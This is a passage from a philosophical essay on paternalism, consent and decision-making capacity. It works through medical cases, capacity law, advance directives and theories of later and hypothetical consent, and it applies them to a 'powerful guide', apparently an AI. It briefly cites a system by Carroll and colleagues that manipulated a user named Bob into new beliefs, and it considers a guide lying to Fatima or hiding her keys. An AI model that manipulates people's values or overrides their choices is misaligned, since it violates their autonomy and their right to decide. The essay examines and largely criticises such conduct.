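To test whether Ruth understands, an assessor asks her to explain in her own words what is wrong, what each treatment involves and what the odds mean. Ruth must also appreciate that this information applies to her. She could recite the odds perfectly and still lack this appreciation, for example if she believes her own foot is fine because the laboratory mixed up the samples. To test her reasoning, the assessor asks how she got from the facts to her decision. If she says she refuses the operation because nothing matters to her more than staying alive, her reason does not support her choice. Finally, she has to communicate a choice,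 by speech or a squeeze of the hand, and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it.

Godwin's patient does well on all of this. She can handle simple numbers, she knows what death is, and she knows that people live fairly normal lives with a prosthetic foot. She simply cares more about keeping the foot than her doctor thinks she should. So her refusal stands, although the doctor may tell her it is a poor choice and urge her to reconsider.

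Depression often affects appreciation in particular. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, describes an early study by Grisso and Appelbaum of 92 people in hospital with major depression. Twenty-two were impaired in understanding, appreciation or reasoning, and half of those had trouble with appreciation. The other 70 showed no such impairment, so a diagnosis of severe depression is not enough to determine whether a patient can decide.

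Pugh argues that a purely intellectual test can also pass people who cannot decide for themselves. His example is Andrea, a clinically depressed patient who understands and remembers her treatment options and can compare how well they work. She does not care what happens to her, because she is convinced, against clear evidence, that everyone despises her. Pugh thinks she cannot make an autonomous choice about treatment, since she cannot see her own well-being as a reason for anything. He would therefore have assessors consider the part a patient's values play in her reasoning. An assessor who is allowed to examine values may also start to correct them. Pugh's safeguard is to examine how Andrea holds her belief, which no evidence can change, and not what the belief is. This may not help much with deep religious or moral convictions, since people often hold those in the same way.

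### Competent to accept but not to refuse

Assessors must also decide how much of each ability Ruth needs. If they set the threshold low, they will let some people come to harm through decisions they were not really able to make, but a high threshold will take decisions away from people who could have made them. In *Deciding for Others*, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend a sliding scale, on which a patient must show more ability before a choice stands if its likely consequences are worse. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in Re T, holding that a more serious decision required a greater capacity.

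The bioethicists Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected that, under the scale, a person can be able to accept a treatment but unable to refuse it, which is strange because she has to understand and weigh the same facts either way. Suppose that fever has left Ruth a little muddled, so that her abilities are middling. They are good enough for her to accept the amputation, because accepting carries a 1% risk of death, but not good enough for her to refuse it, because refusing carries a 50% risk. If she accepts, the surgeon has her consent, and if she refuses, she lacks capacity and the surgeon may operate anyway. Her answer therefore seems to make no difference to whether she loses the foot.

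Culver and Gert think it is sometimes right for doctors to overrule an irrational refusal, but they want doctors who do so to admit it instead of reporting that the patient was incompetent. The scale also requires someone to judge which outcome is worse. Ruth sees losing a foot as the grave and irreversible harm, so an assessor who ranks the options by the risk of death has already sided with the doctor.

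Pugh rejects three defences of the scale. One is that dangerous decisions are harder to understand. Some are, but a patient who is bleeding heavily can easily grasp what will happen without a transfusion, while a very complicated board game can carry no risk. Another is that a more able person's autonomy is worth more, so only a very able patient's choice can outweigh a very great harm. But being very good at choosing lunch doesn't make a person's choice of lunch more worthy of respect. Pugh thinks a choice's value comes from its importance to the life the person wants to lead.

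The most plausible defence of a higher threshold is that wrongly letting an incapable patient refuse does more damage when her life is at stake, so assessors should be more careful. Pugh agrees, but points out that the opposite mistake also gets worse as the stakes rise, since being wrongly denied a say over one's own foot is worse than being wrongly denied a say over a sandwich. A higher threshold makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. He suggests that assessors should instead demand better evidence of the same level of ability. For Ruth, that might mean a second interview when her fever is down, or a second assessor, if treatment can wait that long.

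Feinberg's essay contains an idea close to this one, that the stranger the choice, the more elaborate the tribunal's procedures and the stricter its standards of evidence should be. This rule is better than his later one, which requires more voluntariness as the harm grows, because a patient can pass a more thorough test without having to choose more voluntarily.

### When the refusal becomes the evidence

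Even a fair threshold does not help if the assessor reads the result off the choice. The reasoning can go like this:

1. Anyone able to weigh the options would give great weight to staying alive.
2. This patient refuses the treatment that would keep her alive.
3. So she is not able to weigh the options.

The conclusion may be true, but the same argument would imply that every patient who refuses treatment is unable to make that decision. It relies on the patient's choice, when the test is meant to assess how the patient reached it.

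Feinberg's tribunal comes close to judging a choice by its content alone. In the case where Roe wants to harm himself, the only evidence against him is what he asks for. Feinberg says Roe may try to convince a panel, but calls success an "unlikely event". He argues that most people who want to injure themselves are not choosing freely, so a strange request is a good reason to look more closely. That seems to justify starting an inquiry, but if the inquiry finds no illness, confusion or pressure, the strangeness of the request cannot justify concluding that the choice was not free.

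In Re T, Lord Donaldson said that a patient with capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". But English law also requires the patient to be able to weigh information, and it is not easy to apply both rules to the same person. Pugh cites a later case in which the judge found that a woman with anorexia lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight overpowered all her other thoughts. That finding may well have been correct, but a devout Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood might also say that one consideration overrides all the rest, and courts do not usually conclude that he cannot weigh information. To tell the two cases apart, an assessor needs evidence from outside the refusal, such as whether the person can discuss the overriding thought at all or regards it as an illness that has taken her over.

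The timing of capacity tests adds to the bias. A doctor has little reason to question the capacity of a patient who agrees with her, so patients who refuse are likely to be tested more often. A guide that checks capacity only when someone ignores its advice won't find out how many of the people who accept its advice lack capacity.

### How far assessors agree

Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, followed 195 consecutive admissions to the internal medicine ward of a university hospital in Lausanne. Thirty-eight patients could not consent because they were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. A senior psychiatrist assessed the others and judged 14 more incapable. Experienced clinicians on the ward correctly identified 57.1% of the patients the psychiatrist judged incapable and 96.5% of those judged capable.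 A standard questionnaire did worse, correctly identifying 35.7% of the incapable patients and 91.6% of the capable ones.

The percentages are consistent with the clinicians agreeing with the psychiatrist on 8 of the 14 patients the psychiatrist found incapable and 138 of the 143 found capable. So the clinicians missed six people whom the psychiatrist would have stopped from deciding, and the psychiatrist would have let five of the about 13 people they thought incapable decide. High agreement about the capable majority can hide a lot of disagreement about the few patients for whom the test matters. The psychiatrist could also have been wrong, since the clinicians were compared with one expert's opinion and nobody can look up the true answer.

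Assessors seem to agree less on harder cases. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five physicians with experience of assessing dementia patients watched videotaped interviews with 45 older people, 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide for clinicians, reports that five physicians who judged capacity from videotape agreed no more often than chance would predict. Five is a small sample, and structured interviews may have improved agreement since. But the physicians all saw the same tapes, so the disagreement must have come from the physicians and the standards they applied.

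### Support first, or support only

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, contains rules against several of these mistakes. Assessors must presume that an adult has capacity, and may not conclude otherwise until they have taken all practicable steps to help her decide. They may not infer incapacity merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Others may then decide for her, in her best interests and restricting her freedom as little as possible.

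The duty to help first can matter a lot in practice. In *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) compared 30 patients with 30 healthy people and found a significant difference in understanding, which is probably the ability that a clearer explanation can improve most. They also designed a version of the standard interview that uses visual aids.

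Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity, the standing to make decisions that the law will honour, on an equal basis with everyone else. It obliges states to give them the support they need to use it. General Comment No. 1 (2014), from the committee that monitors the convention, concludes that no deficit in mental ability, real or supposed, can justify taking this standing away, even for a single decision. It says that states should therefore replace substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides according to what is objectively best for the person, with supported decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it says that others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

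The committee objects that assessors apply tests like the Act's in a discriminatory way, and that such tests rest on the assumption that people can see accurately into other people's minds. The Act is open to the first objection because, of two people who are equally unable to weigh a decision, only the one with an impairment of the mind or brain can lose the right to make it. The study from Lausanne and the one with the videotapes suggest that the second objection has merit.

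Suppose Ruth has dementia and cannot remember the odds, but says whenever anyone asks that she wants to keep her foot. Under the Act, her doctors would repeat the explanation, write it down and bring in someone she trusts. If she still could not keep the facts in mind, they could decide to operate, though they would have to take her wishes into account. On the committee's view, her dementia gives them no authority to decide for her, so she could still refuse the operation and face an even chance of dying. Soft paternalists will object that a refusal she cannot connect with its consequences is hardly her own choice. The committee can reply that guardians have long said the same about disabled people's choices, often wrongly.

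Pugh doesn't take up the dispute, but he thinks his account lends some indirect support to keeping the link between ability and legal standing. Governments disagree about it too. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they read it as allowing substituted decisions in some circumstances. The committee's position seems strongest when a person's wishes are steady and clear, as Ruth's are. When wishes are confused or contradictory, somebody has to interpret them, and the interpreter may have as much power as a guardian but fewer criteria to meet. A statement Ruth wrote before the dementia would help only if it deserves more weight than what she says now.

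### Twelve and forty-two

In Godwin's example, a second patient has the same infection and the same odds as Ruth. He gives the same answer for the same reasons, and understands the numbers, death and prosthetic feet equally well. But he is twelve, and the doctor tells him that she does not have to respect his choice.

The usual explanation for treating adults and children differently is that children lack abilities that adults have. Godwin, who calls this the incapacities explanation, objects that if the doctor thinks refusing is a mistake, then Ruth has made it too. Ruth's other abilities did not lead her to a better decision about her foot, so it is unclear why they should protect that decision. Adults are on average better than children at looking after themselves, which explains why there are fewer occasions for paternalism with adults, but not why an adult and a child who are equally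 bad at the same thing should be treated differently.

Godwin also separates the ability to decide well from the ability to carry out a decision. One of her characters agrees that sugar will give him diabetes and resolves to give it up, but cannot stop eating it. He would easily pass a clinical test of capacity, since such tests assess only the ability to decide. Most people would object to putting him on a list of people shops may not sell sweets to, but would happily lock the biscuit tin to stop a child with the same weakness.

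Defenders of the incapacities explanation have tried to find something that all children lack, such as the ability to think about their own future. Godwin cites an experiment in which Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff asked young children to imagine a future situation and choose what they would need for it. 74% of three-year-olds, 91% of four-year-olds and 97% of five-year-olds chose correctly. Older children may still plan badly, but some adults do too, for example by neglecting their pensions.

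The philosopher Tamar Schapiro instead argues that children do not yet have a settled point of view of their own, so what they do, good or bad, is not fully their choice, and interfering with it does not violate them. Godwin replies that no standard of this kind picks out the right people, because a loose one includes all but the youngest children and a strict one excludes most adults. In a twenty-year study by Anne Colby and Lawrence Kohlberg, fewer than 10% of the participants ever came to judge moral questions by principles that went beyond convention.

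Godwin rejects the argument that age is a convenient stand-in for ability because the state cannot examine everybody. The state often examines people, Godwin replies, for instance before it lets them drive, and the doctor who has just questioned the boy knows far more about him than his date of birth. English law partly accepts this. A child under 16 who understands enough about a treatment can validly consent to it, but someone with parental responsibility may override a refusal if the treatment is in the child's best interests, and Pugh notes that this power lasts until the child turns 18. The rules for children therefore contain the same asymmetry between consent and refusal that Culver and Gert found so odd in the sliding scale.

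Godwin argues that the special duties of parents also fail to justify treating children and adults differently, because those duties don't establish when anyone may interfere with a child, only who may. She suspects that people give too little weight to how humiliating coercion is for a child, and perhaps too much to a child's welfare compared with an adult's, rather than concluding that the state should police adults' diets.

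Her argument is hard to answer for anyone who thinks ability alone decides whether a choice should stand. One could defend an age limit on other grounds. Everyone who grows up spends time on both sides of it, so it does not rank people permanently, as a test of intelligence would. Overriding the boy now also makes it much more likely that he will live to make his own decisions. These grounds may justify the amputation, but anyone who relies on them concedes that the boy's answer was no worse than Ruth's.

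Godwin asks whether, if adults may override children because adults are generally more capable, people who are more capable than the average adult may override the average adult. The same question applies to any powerful guide. The natural reply is that anyone who passes a certain threshold has the right to decide, so Ruth keeps hers even against a guide that thinks better than she does in every way. But the boy has shown the same abilities as Ruth, so if those are all the decision about the foot requires, he has the right to decide too.

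## Appeals to what the person would, did or will endorse

Suppose the doctor amputates the twelve-year-old's infected foot although he refuses. She may say that he will thank her when he is thirty. If he had told her a year ago never to let him die just to save a limb, she could say that she was following his instructions. If he had arrived unconscious, she could say that he would surely have agreed. In each case, she claims that she isn't overruling the boy because he agrees with her at another time or would agree in other circumstances.

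A guide that can show that a person would, did or will endorse its intervention has a better answer to Feinberg than one that only knows what is best for him. Feinberg leaves the final decision to the person, and this guide claims to be carrying out that decision. But the person is refusing now, so the guide has chosen to follow his hypothetical, past or future judgment over his present one.

### Tied to the mast

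Dworkin's early essay treats Odysseus as the easy case. If he tells his sailors that he has changed his mind, they may ignore him, because he wanted them to guard against such a change.

Neither earlier consent nor expected later approval usually makes it permissible to override someone's present refusal. Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent*, describes Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and asks a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, he loses his nerve. He always does at the crucial moment and always regains it afterwards, so the friend knows that Alfred will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong for the friend to do it. By contrast, if Alfred had promised to help someone move house, he could not cancel the promise by announcing that he took it back.

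Dougherty argues that autonomy does not explain the difference, because yesterday's decision was as much Alfred's own as today's. Dougherty instead explains it by the benefits of a general rule under which a present refusal overrides earlier consent, even if the rule does no good in some particular case. The rule covers only refusals made in a suitable state of mind, so the sailors may hold Odysseus if the song has driven him mad.

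The philosopher Andy Egan invented a harder version of the Sirens case. His Subtle Sirens leave their listeners calm and rational but make them want, above everything else, to go on listening. Dougherty thinks sailors who keep Odysseus tied up in this version are kidnapping him. In a show of hands at a conference, 27 people thought the sailors could keep him tied up and 10 disagreed. The majority cannot say that Odysseus is mad, so they must think his old aims have more authority because an enchantment produced the new ones.

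People with bipolar disorder or recurring psychosis can face Odysseus's problem every few years. While they are well, some of them write a psychiatric advance directive, which states which treatments they want or refuse in a crisis. In a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, the writer asks doctors to treat him even if he resists.

Whether such a request can give doctors permission depends on whether consent can be irrevocable. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent to what others do to one's body can always be revoked. In her main example, a video that spread online in 2013, a terrified woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a canyon, about to swing into it on a rope, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He promises not to, then pushes her and laughs. Jessica later revealed that she had told him earlier that day, "If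 I can't jump, you need to push me," and that she was glad he had done it. Sun thinks Clayton seriously wronged her even though he had her consent beforehand and her approval afterwards.

One of Sun's two arguments is that people who commit themselves in advance may lack information about their later situation. Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of canyon swings without learning how afraid she would be at the edge. Sun compares this to agreeing to wear a particular dress, unaltered, in a year. You may know everything about the dress and still not know whether you will be pregnant by then. This argument seems weak against many psychiatric directives, because someone who has been through four manic episodes knows much more about what a fifth would be like than Jessica knew about how she would feel at the edge.

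Sun's other argument would apply even to someone with perfect foresight. She thinks that the power to consent protects both autonomy, which concerns the aims a person endorses when calm, and bodily integrity, which concerns how she experiences her body at a particular moment. Fear may take away a person's autonomy, but she still experiences what others do to her body. Sun concludes that nobody has the authority to take away her future self's power to say stop. Suppose a woman agrees to sex, knowing that she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to go through with it. If her partner carries on, he rapes her, and the more frantic she is, the worse it seems. Dougherty had suggested that a surgeon might plausibly continue an operation without anaesthetic on a patient who had agreed to it and now begged him to stop, but Sun thinks the surgeon would be violating the patient.

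Suppose a woman tells her family, while she is well, that if she is ever close to suicide she wants them to get her into hospital, even against her will. When the breakdown comes, she pleads with them not to, but they do it anyway, and the doctors lock her in a room. Sun agrees that the family should do this, but thinks the guilt they feel is appropriate because they have infringed the woman's bodily integrity without her consent.

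On this view, the case for taking her to hospital rests on the danger to her life and on what matters to her. Her earlier request is excellent evidence of what matters to her, and a written directive can also settle things no doctor could guess, such as which drug makes her feel worst. But neither means that she agrees to the admission, so the doctors have to keep listening to her and asking whether they still need to hold her.

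That seems right for force against someone's body. Sun limits her argument to such cases and accepts that people can give up property permanently, as when they make a gift. But much of what a powerful guide does involves no touching. Suppose Fatima had asked her guide last month to hide her car keys on concert nights. Sun's argument would not rule out hiding them tonight. Dougherty's rule might, because it also covers property, so Fatima could still cancel the arrangement while calm.

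Dementia can also set a person's later wishes against their earlier ones. Feinberg held roughly that we should follow whichever wish the person formed in the better state of mind. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tests this view with a creature that is muddled for its whole life except for five lucid minutes. It has always liked wearing its red hat, but during those minutes it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang does not know what they should do. In Sun's case, a woman signs a request for euthanasia in the event that she becomes incompetent, then develops dementia and wants to go on living. Killing her would be a serious wrong, however lucid she was when she signed.

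Davis (2004), in *Precedent Autonomy and Subsequent Consent*, thinks that following a wish someone does not have now can still respect them, just as people can celebrate an event long after it happened. He suggests that the earlier wish may deserve priority when a person's competence is declining, and the later one when it is rising. This fits the twelve-year-old better than the woman who wants to live. The boy's doctor would follow what he will think as an adult, which she can only predict.

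### A wager on later approval

Dworkin wrote that a parent who restricts a child is wagering that the child will later recognise the restriction's wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent". It can justify restricting a child, but not in ways the child will never come to accept.

Rosemary Carter built a theory on this idea in her thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), and an article, *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). As Van De Veer summarizes her conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), the person must have agreed to the intervention beforehand or must come to agree with it afterwards. Later agreement includes being disposed to agree if someone asked or supplied a relevant fact. In her thesis, Carter treats meeting this requirement as necessary for any justified paternalism, and as sufficient unless the agreement comes from ignorance, a logical mistake or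 a "warping" of the person's preferences.

Many philosophers have denied that later approval can be consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats Tziporah Kasachkoff's example that if someone steals my property and I later approve, my approval does not turn the theft into a loan. Consent lets people control what others may do to them, and it cannot do that if everyone has to wait to see whether it is given. A right would also protect its holder very little now if a later change of mind might cancel it.

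Chwang's defence begins by separating consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be delighted and still demand that the prankster pay for the bag. You can also consent to a friend's choice of restaurant without wanting to go there. Chwang argues that the attitude that matters in consent is not minding, which means giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation, and that a person can take this attitude after an event as well as before it.

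Chwang defends later approval against several objections by showing that earlier consent faces the same problems. Critics object that the morality of an act should not depend on luck, since lightning might kill the rescued person before he could approve. But a surgeon can also be unlucky if someone forges a patient's consent form. If we judge the surgeon by what she reasonably expected, we should judge the rescuer in the same way. Critics also ask what to do about someone who approves at twenty, regrets at thirty and approves again at forty. Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, and that nobody has a simple rule for those cases either.

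Sun replies to Chwang with a case about a broken nose. A patient agrees to an operation to restore its function and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether patients will like the results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient loves his new nose and will not complain or sue. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged the patient, and it is hard to disagree.

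The better the surgeon is at predicting, the more the example counts against Chwang's view. If a reasonable expectation of approval could justify an act, a refusal would count least against the guide who predicts best. Chwang might reply that the patient's earlier refusal outweighs his later view, as Chwang allows that refusals often do in sexual cases. But paternalism always involves someone who has not agreed, and often someone who has refused, so with this exception the rule could justify few paternalistic acts.

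### Approval that the guide has produced

An agent that forecasts a person's approval can also easily make the forecast come true by changing what the person approves of. A mad scientist could grab passers-by, do what he likes to them and then brainwash them into not minding. Carroll and colleagues' system did something similar when it turned Bob into a believer.

Chwang thinks cases like Bob's are manageable, since the opinion someone held before the brainwashing should count for more than the opinion it produced. But a child raised in a cult has no earlier opinion to replace. The child grows up with the cult's values and later approves of the restrictions that came with them. Ordinary parents also teach their children the values by which the children will one day judge them. Chwang answers by looking at how the approval came about. Brainwashing produces approval by bypassing a person's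 reason, whereas a walker pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still think the matter over and be furious. He leaves it "nebulous" which causes of approval are legitimate.

Carter's exceptions and Chwang's causal test suggest the following conditions for approval to count.

1. The person can reason about what happened, and knows what the guide did, why, and what else it could have done.
2. She approves by values that the intervention did not instil, and that the guide did not cultivate in order to win her approval.
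3. She can condemn the guide without suffering for it, and hears about the matter from others as well as from the guide.
4. The guide settled in advance when it would ask her and what answer would count against it, so that it cannot wait for her to waver in its favour.

These conditions exclude Bob and the mad scientist's victims, but the second, read strictly, also excludes most children. A woman may be grateful that her parents made her practise the piano only because the practice taught her to love music. One could relax the condition and ask whether her love of music would survive if she learned exactly how she acquired it and got to know people who live happily without it. Her approval could then count, but so could the approval of people who leave a cult, hear the whole story and go back, and perhaps it should. However, a skilful enough guide could instil values that survived any such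 examination, so the relaxed condition gives the least protection against the guides most able to abuse it.

Suppose someone's approval passes the strict version, meaning she approves because the intervention served aims she would have had anyway. Then the intervention seems to have been justified because it served those aims, and her approval confirms this. When the guide acted, she had not yet approved, and the guide had only a forecast that depended on the same aims. So when later approval meets the conditions that make it trustworthy, it adds little as a permission.

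Later endorsement can still be useful as a check. If a guide restrains a thousand people and half of them condemn it, under conditions it did not control, it has learned that it is bad at predicting what people want. Later condemnation can also require a guide to stop. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers the walker at Mill's bridge, who objects after someone has pulled him back. If the rescuer could not have known that he would object, his objection does not show that the rescue was wrong, but it makes any further interference wrong. Carter would have to say that the rescue itself was unjustified if the walker could not be persuaded to accept it. The Victorian Web's view is more believable, and it lets the walker end the interference by disagreeing with it, which a forecast of his endorsement does not.

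### What an unconscious patient would say

Doctors often act on hypothetical consent, which is approval that a person has not given but would give under stated better conditions. If an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive, doctors give it and say she would have agreed if she had been awake.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two reasons to doubt that this justifies anything. Imaginary consent looks no more use than imaginary water is to a thirsty person. And even if it did count for something, it seems to drop out of the explanation:

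1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent.
2. The patient would consent because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the patient's reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work.

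Enoch accepts the argument up to the fourth step. He thinks the fifth does not follow, because many different reasons could lead a patient to agree. She might fear death, love her children or want to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor does not need to know which. If the transfusion is permissible whenever the patient would agree, and only then, the fact that she would agree explains something. Similarly, the fact that a substance dissolves in water can explain what it does in the body, whatever physical structure makes it soluble.

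Enoch thinks the reason a patient would refuse treatment also matters. He compares two more unconscious patients, both of whom would refuse the transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch is confident that doctors may treat the second, but much less sure about the first. Her religious commitment is close to the centre of who she is, so treating her is what he calls "an assault on her self". Treating the other patient is not, because he would gladly be rid of his fear.

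Enoch concludes that consent protects both non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deepest commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the final say. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation, but it can't protect sovereignty. When Enoch asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, none of his deep commitments are at stake. But the decision about his salt is his to make, so it doesn't matter what he would have decided in some other frame of mind.

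This explains why "she would have agreed" sounds reasonable when said of someone who is unconscious but outrageous when she is objecting. Fatima's guide may be right that she would stay at home if she had a fuller sense of what deafness is like, and it is good to tell her so. But that does not give the guide her permission, because she is awake and has decided. Enoch makes the same point about politics, arguing that a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if it ruled in line with everyone's deep commitments.

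Dworkin's early essay argues that rational people would agree to some paternalistic laws as "social insurance policies", because everyone knows that people are sometimes weak, rash or ignorant. He admits that such an agreement would give the state almost unlimited power unless it had strict limits. One of his limits is that the laws should protect goods such as health, which he thinks anyone would want whatever else they wanted. Gunderson doubts that there are any such goods. For each one, we can imagine a person whose values would lead him to reject it, and some people might turn down even greater intelligence because others would envy them for it. Even if Dworkin is right about what rational people would agree to, Enoch's argument implies that this hypothetical agreement cannot replace an actual vote.

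### Selves that are truer or better informed

Mr. R., the paralysed rider, is awake and competent when he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Ben-Moshe's internal paternalist still claims to speak for him, and Ben-Moshe distinguishes two selves that this paternalist might appeal to. Mr. R.'s true self consists of the fairly stable values most central to his outlook. The evidence for it is mostly in his past, such as what he told his wife two years before the accident. His ideal self is who he would be with a fuller imagination and more coherent values. His actual wishes may conflict, for example if he wants to die this week but also wants, more than anything, to see his son get married next year.

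A patient may reply that he does not want to obey his ideal self any more than he wants to obey a stranger. Ben-Moshe therefore also asks whether the person could come to accept the supposed standard by deliberating from his present point of view. If only a blow to the head or some non-rational conversion would lead him to accept it, the standard is external to him in an important way, even if it is in some sense his own. This test also limits how long a guide can appeal to the person's ideal self. If Mr. R. talks the matter through over an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values, rather than keep insisting, mistakenly or as a bluff, that the real Mr. R. disagrees.

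The time limit is the most useful part of the account because it lets the actual person prove the guide wrong. It works best when the guide only delays something. A few months on a ventilator can count as time to deliberate, but a patient who reconsiders after an amputation can't get the foot back. Even the delay imposes treatment that Mr. R. has competently refused, and Ben-Moshe does not resolve Enoch's worry about sovereignty. He suggests that internal paternalism may promote autonomy, since it protects people from choices that are not fully their own. That is true only if autonomy means an ability rather than a right to decide.

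Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a far more ambitious standard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should hand him box B. Yudkowsky then imagines an extremely capable AI doing something similar for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. He recognized the dangers and wanted disagreement to block an action more easily than agreement could bring one about. He also used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to her as she is now.

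He and Ben-Moshe disagree about wishes that are far from what a person now wants. Fred will see the point as soon as someone opens the box. But a wish he would reach only after a thousand years of reflection might look monstrous to him today, and by Ben-Moshe's test the guide could not impose it if Fred could not reach it by his own reasoning. These distant wishes make the proposal more than ordinary good advice, but only the AI could check them. If the AI announced that humanity's extrapolated volition required something terrible, people could not tell whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake in the calculation.

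### Whether there is anyone in there to consult

All these proposals assume that a definite set of wishes remains once a guide corrects someone's errors. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenge this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They criticize the branch of economics that tries to satisfy the preferences people would have without their mistakes. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this inner agent exists.

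A cafeteria customer picks cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. An economist may want to know which he really prefers, and so imagine him with unlimited attention, knowledge, memory and self-control. This improved customer may still want cake when he sees it first, without making any error of reasoning. To say that he would choose fruit, one has to add either an assumption about rationality (that a rational person's tastes do not vary with the display) or the guide's own view of the good (that the customer ought to care more about his health).

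The criticism doesn't affect the example of Fred's diamond, because Fred has an aim and a false belief, and correcting the belief is enough to determine what a helper should do. It weakens Conly's argument about the smoker, who could know more and still not know how to weigh cigarettes against time with his grandchildren. Enoch's test, based on which desire the person himself endorses, can help with someone who hates his habit, but not with the many people who are also unsure which of their desires they endorse.

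L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for the instruction to imagine someone who knows more. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's fanciful example is becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it tell you it is wonderful, but they are judging as vampires, and you can't know what it is like until you are one. Her realistic example is having a first child. A person deciding whether to have one cannot weigh the outcomes by imagining what each would be like for her, because she lacks the experience she would need to imagine them.

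Even if a guide with data on thousands of parents could predict perfectly how satisfied a woman would be as a parent, it would still have to decide whether to use her present standards or the ones she would have then. She can learn what parenthood is like only by becoming a parent, and she would then judge it by a parent's values rather than by the values she has now, which the decision is supposed to serve. No fully informed version of her stands outside both lives and compares them. Mr. R. is in the same position. A forecast that he would be content after two years on the ventilator would not show whether he had discovered that such a life is good or had come to want less.

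Paul suggests that people can make these choices by asking whether they want to find out who they will become. Mr. R. can ask himself that today, and his doctors cannot predict the answer for him. The appeal to what someone would want with full knowledge therefore fails when a choice would transform him, and what remains is mostly a reason to let him decide. The doctors can still arrange for Mr. R. to meet people who have lived with such injuries, as long as they remember that the experience has already changed those people too.

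### Whose wishes people follow

A guide who lacks evidence about what someone's better self would want may rely on their own preferences instead. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), by the economists Sandro Ambuehl, B. Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels, tested for this in the laboratory. The experiment let some participants, called choice architects, decide which options other participants would have. Each option was a combination of payments at different dates. Choosers could take money sooner or wait for it, unless an architect had removed the impatient options.

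Choice architects often removed impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that the choosers would benefit. They also did this when every payment lay in the future, so a wish to protect people from the pull of immediate cash does not fully explain their behavior.

The experiment could also distinguish two ways of projecting oneself onto another person. An architect who regrets her own impatience might assume that others share her weakness and remove the options she wishes she could resist. Or she might try to bring other people's choices into line with her own aspirations. The results fitted only the second pattern, as architects who had patient ideals imposed them on others. People's behaviour in the laboratory also predicted their support for real paternalistic policies.

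These architects were deciding about small sums for strangers, whereas a spouse or a family doctor knows the person much better. When doctors act for a patient's true or ideal self, Ben-Moshe asks that they, or others such as relatives, know him well, deliberate with him at length and beware of imposing their own values. Good intentions may not be enough to prevent that imposition, since the architects thought they were helping. A better safeguard is to write down what the person has said and done that supports the claim about his deeper wishes, and to show it to somebody with different ideals. If the intern had never heard what Mr. R. told his wife, she could still have believed that he deeply wanted to live, but her only evidence would have been that she would want to live in his place.

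## Correcting beliefs, steering choices and using force

The choice architects in the laboratory could have given advice, but many of them removed options instead. Fatima's guide has more ways to protect her hearing. It could show her the test results and argue with her, or withhold interviews in which elderly drummers say that their ears are fine. It could arrange for earplugs to come with every ticket she buys unless she declines them. It could also tell her, falsely, that one more concert will leave her deaf, or it could hide the keys.

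Cholbi's ranking treats the lie as a deeper intrusion than hiding the keys because the lie interferes with Fatima's reasoning, even though it leaves her options open. Hiding the keys only takes away an option. A guide that ranks its methods only by how much force they use will therefore underestimate how intrusive lying is.

Honest argument does best on both counts. In the ideal case, as Dworkin describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes she has been given reasons, the reasons support her choice, and she acts because of them. The other methods depart from this in some way.

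### Choosing what someone gets to know

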